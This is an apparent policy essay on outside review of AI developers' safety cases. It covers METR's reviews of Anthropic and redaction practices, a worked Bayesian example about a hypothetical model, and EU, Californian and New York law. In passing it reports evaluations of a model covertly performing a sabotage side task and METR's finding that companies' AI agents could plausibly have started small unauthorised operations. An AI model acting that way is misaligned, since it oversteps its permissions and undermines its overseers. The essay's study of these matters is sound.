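Some of Anthropic's private answers to METR changed METR's assessment. In one, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Other private answers persuaded METR to drop or downgrade its objections. METR marked where this had happened, so readers know which objections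 Anthropic answered privately.

A report can also leave out most of its evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redaction in that part of its February report, but that the argument relied substantially on private material, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey of 16 employees. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Readers should therefore check what evidence supports each conclusion, as well as what has been redacted.

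### From a veto to a right to redact

A developer can control a review by removing parts of it or by blocking its publication. Anthropic had both powers over the March review. It used only the power to remove material, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR said at the time that it wanted to end vetoes and limit the developer to redactions.

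A developer's veto over publication can influence a reviewer even if the developer never uses it. If the developer does use it, readers may never hear of the review. Anthropic reduced this second problem in March by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published.

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had a different weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which private information to disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations in February and March, but could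 not have made them very hard to shut down.

No company could veto the public report, but any company could withdraw without disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after a bad result. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without any note. It would be better to name the participants at the start and announce any withdrawal.

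The arrangement announced on 15 October, which put six METR employees in Anthropic's offices, went further. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

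Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors, who each work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised. The most serious problem may also lie outside the agreed scope, as the unfiltered contractor platforms lay outside the scope of Anthropic's February report.

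The table compares the terms of METR's main reviews.

| Subject and date | What METR saw | The developer's power over publication | What METR left out at the developer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written answers, one interview | Review before publication | Answers to the checklist |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Detail on one minor point |
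| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some private material | Veto | Nothing |
| Agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and company data | Redaction and silent withdrawal | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence it found most informative |

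The two reviews with no redactions were also among those with the least access. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer has been, because a review based on little confidential information needs few redactions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November assessment is the hardest of these to interpret, because METR saw a great deal but could publish little of what mattered most. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

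Anthropic shared test scores for models it had not released and was more open than METR expected. But it could refuse individual requests, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

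The main published evidence is the estimate of about 1.9 mentioned earlier, from an index that combines many benchmarks. Its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the other assumptions that widened the range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

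METR reported that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Some of the published evidence was much weaker. In informal polls, for example, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it concerns individual productivity rather than the company's progress. When a developer removes the best evidence, public debate can easily focus on the weaker evidence that remains.

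Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check ended before METR reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. METR disclosed that the check had been dropped, and readers should treat the question as unanswered.

### What a reader can still infer

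METR's conclusion still has some value despite the redactions, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions and had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything important. The estimate of about two is therefore METR's own opinion, formed after seeing the private data.

The value of that opinion depends on how well METR interprets such data. Suppose a reader who has seen only the public figures thinks it equally likely that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled or that it has risen much less. The reader also thinks METR, after seeing the private evidence, would report a doubling 75% of the time if it had happened and 25% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a report of a doubling would raise the reader's probability from 50% to 75%. The two reporting rates should reflect only what the private evidence added, since the reader has already counted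 the public figures.

If a second team saw the same private evidence, made unrelated errors and agreed, the probability would rise to 90%. In practice the two teams would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. But a second review would still help, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets.

It is harder to infer what the redacted evidence contains. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case for acceleration is stronger than its published one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So the evidence may not be decisive, even though METR found it informative.

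METR provides a helpful table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that this table and notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

Unlike a general statement that "some information is confidential", the table lets readers see which conclusions they can't check and gives a regulator a list of specific things to ask for. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and a reader can see from the table that Anthropic withheld the details behind that finding. The table doesn't show whether a withheld item supported or weakened a conclusion, or how strongly.

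### Levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors label their work with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, the best of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. This is the recommended minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the result. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

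METR's pilot is a good example of AAL-1 because it relied on Anthropic's written answers and a single interview. The November assessment was closer to AAL-2. METR studied the company rather than one model and had far more data, though Anthropic could still refuse requests and drop a check. Even employee-like access would not reach AAL-4, since employees can also be misled.

The levels are useful mainly for showing what a review has not ruled out. A verdict of "low risk" at AAL-1 means roughly "low risk, if what the company told us is true and complete". Companies may advertise the level as a safety grade, even though a thorough audit can find that a system is dangerous. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if regulators adopted the scheme. That is a reason to question how much auditing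 they recommend, but hardly to doubt that some audits check more than others.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A confidential review of M would lapse if the developer replaced the filter the reviewer had tested. Readers can't see such a change when the details are secret, so the developer should have to announce it.

### Evidence instead of verdicts

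*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that it was premature to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI. These claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

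Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists. They would form their own hypotheses about risk, look for many kinds of evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could disagree with the evaluators' judgement. She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about how their rivals handle safety problems to try the same methods. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

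The last of these benefits is the most relevant to commercial bias. A lenient reviewer and a careful one can both write "we agree that the risk is low". If they publish their evidence, other experts can tell which reviewer was careful, so a developer gains less by choosing the lenient one.

Even if the evidence is public, a regulator eventually needs someone to reach a verdict. Brundage and colleagues add that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. She points out that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

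Cotra's proposal also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can often explain how it monitors its AI agents without helping a rival build a more capable model. Evidence of how AI speeds up research is much harder to publish without revealing how to do it. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, her employer's assessment of this speedup fell well short of her ideal for this reason.

### When secrecy is justified

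Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help people misuse a model, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The security concern applies to reviewers as well as the public. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment, although the developer may then be able to see what the reviewers look at.

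The commercial reason is harder to judge. Anthropic said that the redactions in METR's November assessment were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds. Keeping such information from rivals protects Anthropic's lead, and it also protects the public if faster progress is dangerous. Anthropic would have given the same explanation whichever motive mattered more, so the explanation is weak evidence of its motives.

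A developer's reason for not publishing evidence may not be a reason to withhold it from someone who would keep it confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic declined because publishing the material could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could still share it confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

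His point is sound as far as the stated reason goes. Anthropic could still object that every extra copy makes a leak more likely and that a parliamentary committee may not be equipped to protect trade secrets, but those concerns are about how to share the material safely. Committee members or their advisers could read it in a secure room, for example. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for auditors, and also suggest having AI summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. Whoever receives the summary would need some assurance that the developer had not influenced it.

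### Rules for withheld evidence

The developer should have to state that the withheld evidence exists, what kind it is and which conclusion depends on it. This statement should appear where the argument relies on the evidence, and the requirement should cover material the developer never wrote into the safety case as well as passages it removed. M's developer might write, "We have withheld the results of 40 attempts to bypass the filter. Our claim that the filter works depends mainly on them." A regulator would then know what to request, and the developer couldn't later deny having the results.

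An independent reviewer should then read the evidence and confirm the reason for withholding it. METR's four criteria are a good starting point, but the reviewer should also say whether the public wording is as cautious as the private evidence requires. METR did this for Anthropic's August report. If the reason for secrecy will weaken over time, as it does when a training method becomes widely known, the developer should give a date for publishing the evidence or reconsidering the decision to withhold it.

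A favourable claim should get no credit if nobody outside the company has seen the evidence for it. Suppose M's developer says that a confidential test found the filter stopped all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests. The claim is probably worth a little, since few companies invent results outright. But giving credit for it would reward the developer for keeping the test secret, when the developer could get more credit by showing the results to one qualified outsider. The regulator should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds that M is safe unchanged. If the safety case can't justify release without the confidential test, the developer should have to show the results to a qualified outsider before releasing M.

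## Deciding on the case, and what the law lets a regulator demand

By the time someone has to decide on a safety case, reviewers have usually checked only part of it. The person deciding may work for a regulator, sit on the developer's board or buy AI for a large company. Each has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every load-bearing claim is probable enough, usually because outsiders have checked it | The public suffers the harm if the system is unsafe |
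| Accept with conditions | The argument holds for a narrower use, such as fewer users or languages | Some people lose a safe product, or the conditions fail to contain the danger |
| Require reproduction first | An unchecked claim could change the verdict, and the check is worth the delay | Users and the developer lose the benefits in the meantime |
| Reject | A load-bearing claim is false, or nobody can check it and no condition makes it unnecessary | People lose a useful product, and some turn to a less careful rival |

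How sure the regulator needs to be that a model is safe depends on the cost of blocking a safe model and the cost of releasing an unsafe one. Suppose M, the invented chat model, would bring its users and developer $1 billion in benefits if it is safe. If it is unsafe, there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to start an outbreak costing $400 billion, an expected loss of $4 billion. Release is worthwhile only if M is at least four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which means at least an 80% probability that it is safe.

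Each month of delay also costs about $42 million if M is safe and its benefits arrive evenly over two years. Regulators tend to get more blame for a disaster than for delaying a good product, so they should write this figure down before asking for another test.

### Four claims about M

Suppose M's safety case depends on four claims. Outsiders have reproduced the results for two of them. The developer reports a pass on a test for the third but won't say how many versions of the test it tried, so the reviewer gives that pass a discounted likelihood ratio of 2.2. The evidence for the fourth is a security company's report, which the developer is withholding because it could help thieves.

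| Claim | Evidence | Chance it is true before the evidence | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks dangerous questions | Reproduced by a re-run and by new testers | 80% | 95% |
| Every public request passes through the filter | Reproduced with test requests on each known route | 90% | 98% |
| The filter also works in other languages | Developer's own test, discounted | 80% | 90% |
| Nobody can steal M and run it without the filter | Withheld | 80% | 80% |

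M is safe only if all four claims are true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 67%.

Each likelihood ratio applies only to its own claim, so multiplying the ratios doesn't give the right update for all four claims together. The ratios are about 4.8, 5, 2.2 and 1, which multiply to roughly 50. Before any evidence, the chance that all four claims were true was 46%, and a ratio of 50 would raise it to 98%. That is impossible, because there is no evidence about theft, and the claim about it still has only an 80% chance of being true, however good the evidence about the filter is.

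Multiplying the ratios is also wrong when several tests rest on the same assumption. Suppose the developer's biologists wrote a list of dangerous topics. Engineers built the filter from it, the developer used it to test other languages, and the outside testers used it to decide which answers counted as dangerous. If the list leaves out a way of making a pathogen, M could explain that method and still pass every test. A 4% chance of such an omission lowers the probability that M is safe from 67% to 64%, and further tests using the same list could never raise it above 96%. Multiplying would treat each pass as new evidence against an omission that none of the tests could have detected. The outside testers could have avoided most of this problem by writing their own list.

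Claims can also be linked in ways that help. A filter that works well in English is more likely to work in French, so the true figure may be higher than the one calculated by assuming independence. The regulator can set limits on the figure without knowing exactly how the claims are linked. The chance that all four are true can't exceed 80%, the figure for the least certain claim. It can't fall below 63% either, because the chances of each being false (5%, 2%, 10% and 20%) add up to 37%. Doubt about the list lowers the range for the probability that M is safe to between 60% and 77%. The whole range is below the required 80%, so the regulator should not accept the case as it stands.

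### If the withheld claim is checked

The regulator asks the developer to let a reviewer read the security report in a secure room and spend a month trying to get past the security it describes. If there is a serious weakness, the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding it. If the reviewer finds one, the regulator rejects the case until the developer fixes it.

If the reviewer finds nothing, the probability that the claim about theft is true rises from 80% to 98%, and the probability that M is safe rises from 64% to 78%. That is still just below the required probability. But the regulator can now attach a condition that M refuse requests in languages other than English until someone reproduces that test. The case then no longer depends on the discounted claim, and the probability that M is safe rises to 87%. An English-only M would bring smaller benefits, say $800 million, so the required probability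 rises to 83%. Since 87% exceeds this, the regulator can accept the case on that condition.

Releasing the English-only version without the security check would be a mistake, because that version would have only a 71% chance of being safe. The check has an 82% chance of finding nothing, in which case the release would have an expected net benefit of nearly $180 million. The check is therefore worth about $145 million, while a month's delay would cost at most $33 million.

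These verdicts depend heavily on the estimate of harm, the least certain number in the calculation. If the expected loss were $8 billion instead of $4 billion, an English-only release would need a probability of 91%, and the regulator would have to refuse it. If the regulator publishes the estimate, critics can argue about it directly.

### What Europe can demand

The regulator in this example can hold M back, but the European, Californian and New York laws don't require developers to wait for anyone to accept a safety case before they release a model. Regulators mostly act afterwards, and their powers to obtain evidence differ greatly.

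The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules on this access and on choosing experts took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A draft of those rules, described by the law firm CMS, also covered access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that run it. A reviewer checking whether thieves could steal M would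 need that kind of access.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Companies also risk a fine if they answer the office's requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could cost a developer far more than the fine.

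The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

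### When Europe's code requires an outside evaluator

The Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission published a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply.

Companies that sign the code agree to have independent external evaluators test each model for each serious risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They should get enough time (the code's example is at least 20 business days) and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test runs.

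One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must not foresee any materially different route to harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This mostly exempts smaller or cheaper models, since a new flagship will usually score higher. But the company decides whether the exception applies, so a reviewer should treat that decision as another claim to check.

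The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code doesn't specify how much to allow. A sensible minimum would be to apply the usual discount to the company's own tests.

The code also helps counter selective reporting. Companies must keep a detailed description of the evaluations they carry out under the code, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request. This record is the nearest thing in AI to the drug regulator's list of trials, although a company might not count an informal test as one of these evaluations.

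### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

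The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That should deter fraud, but it is less likely to prevent confirmation bias, because a sincere developer could defend an optimistic judgement as reasonable if its rivals made similar ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

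Developers can redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. They also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office has no right under the law to see the underlying tests or repeat them. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped them. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to another Assembly analysis.

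New York also removed requirements from its RAISE Act. The version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) included a yearly independent audit and unredacted safety protocols for state officials. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, includes neither. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on disclosure and false statements closely follow California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original act, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

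But New York also creates an office within its financial regulator, which the large developers fund in proportionate shares. The office can write rules and consider requiring developers to report or publish more. It could use this power to ask for a list of every safety test, including those with bad results. It would have a harder time justifying its own tests of a model, because the law's text mentions reporting and publication but not access to models.

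### Washington relies on consent

The federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary, as is September's White House accord on outside evaluators. Federal testers can ask a developer for a model, but the developer can refuse. The accord doesn't define independence. The government hasn't published its evaluation framework, so outsiders can't judge how thorough a federal test was.

| Law or scheme | Who may demand evidence | Who may reproduce it | What can follow a misleading claim |
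|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The office or its experts, plus evaluators hired under the code | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; in extreme cases, a recall |
| California's SB 53 | State officials receive summaries only | Nobody has a right to | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The new office receives summaries and can write reporting rules | Nobody has a right to | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
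| US framework and accord | Nobody, without the developer's consent | Federal testers or outside evaluators, with consent | No penalty under the schemes themselves |

Other American laws still apply. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. If a model causes harm, the victims can sue for negligence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common. In 1932 a court treated a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver as a breach of duty, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped a cheap outside test might therefore gain little by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

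Congress may go further. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In March, the White House had instead recommended overriding state AI laws without adding federal safety requirements.

### Did developers keep their own rules?

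California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but people often disagree about whether a developer has done so. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes disputes involving four companies. The article draws on a tracker run by The Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises, so it is better evidence of particular disputes than of how often companies comply.

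The clearest case is xAI's. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A later xAI model came in just under the limit, at 49%. The discrepancy with the coding model was easy to see because xAI's framework set a number in advance.

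In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity risk, and critics said that its framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

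The evidence against Google is more circumstantial. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

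Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy it, which left the company's scaling policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his remark is still a good reason to discount a developer's finding that its model is just below a threshold, especially if crossing it would force the company to stop.

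A regulator would need an answer to such a dispute before the release, though a court could settle it long afterwards. The regulator should therefore ask the developer to state in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. If the developer later wants to rely on an ambiguity, the regulator can apply the stricter reading until the two agree.

### What a penalty is worth against an early release

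It is better to compare California's $1 million penalty with what a developer gains from the violation than with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, as Gallagher does. If a new model adds 10% to the sales of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue (about what Gallagher reports for Anthropic), releasing it a month early brings in about $167 million.

| Maximum penalty | Amount for this company | Share of the extra sales |
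|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.6% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 1.8% |
| Senate bill, one violation for 30 days | $7.5 million | 4.5% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 360% |

The company would earn back California's fine in less than five hours. Each misleading statement could count as a separate violation, but it would take 167 of them to cancel the gain. The European fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of receiving the maximum was above about 28%. Since profit is less than sales, a smaller chance might be enough.

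In the earlier calculation, a developer that knew M was unsafe could expect to gain $78 million by applying, because the test passes 20% of unsafe models. If California fined it $1 million every time an unsafe M passed, its expected gain would fall by only $200,000, so a reader should discount M's safety case almost as much as if false statements were legal. To remove the incentive to apply, the penalty would have to be certain and close to $400 million, the developer's whole profit from release. A prompt recall could cost the developer most of that profit.

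Where the law lets officials demand a developer's records, a reader can give somewhat more credit to factual statements such as "We ran five tests", because a former employee or an AI Office request could expose a lie. A statement such as "We judge the risk to be low" deserves the same discount with or without that power, because it is an opinion that a developer can hold sincerely and defend for years.

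### Can public bodies do this work?

Many people doubt that governments have the staff or skill to check a frontier model. The European unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An open letter summarised by Uuk says the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Dean Ball, a policy writer cited by Gallagher, argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

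Ball is probably right about detailed technical standards, but officials can check a claim without writing them. A regulator needs a few competent engineers and access to the servers to find out whether M's filter examines every request. Financial regulation also separates the two jobs. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards, and a government agency oversees the nonprofit.

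The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 36 people working only on such reviews could complete about 100 a year. The European team has many other duties, and the outside reviewers read DeepMind's argument without repeating its tests. But only a few companies build frontier models, and a regulator can rank their claims and begin with one or two from each.

Expertise is harder to find than staff time. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can hire outside experts for particular evaluations. While the code was still in draft, the think tank interface argued that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. Steady demand would give new evaluators a reason to enter the market, and the AI Office could accredit them. The final code has a similar exemption but lets the developer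 choose the evaluator.

The UK's AI Security Institute notes that government testers can also draw on national security expertise. They may therefore recognise a secret detail of a weapon in M's output that a private biologist would miss.

Experts hired by the AI Office would often come from the same small pool as the developers' own evaluators, and have the same friends and former employers. But the Commission would choose them, and developers could not end their work by withdrawing permission. This would let even a small office test a few claims each year without announcing in advance which ones.
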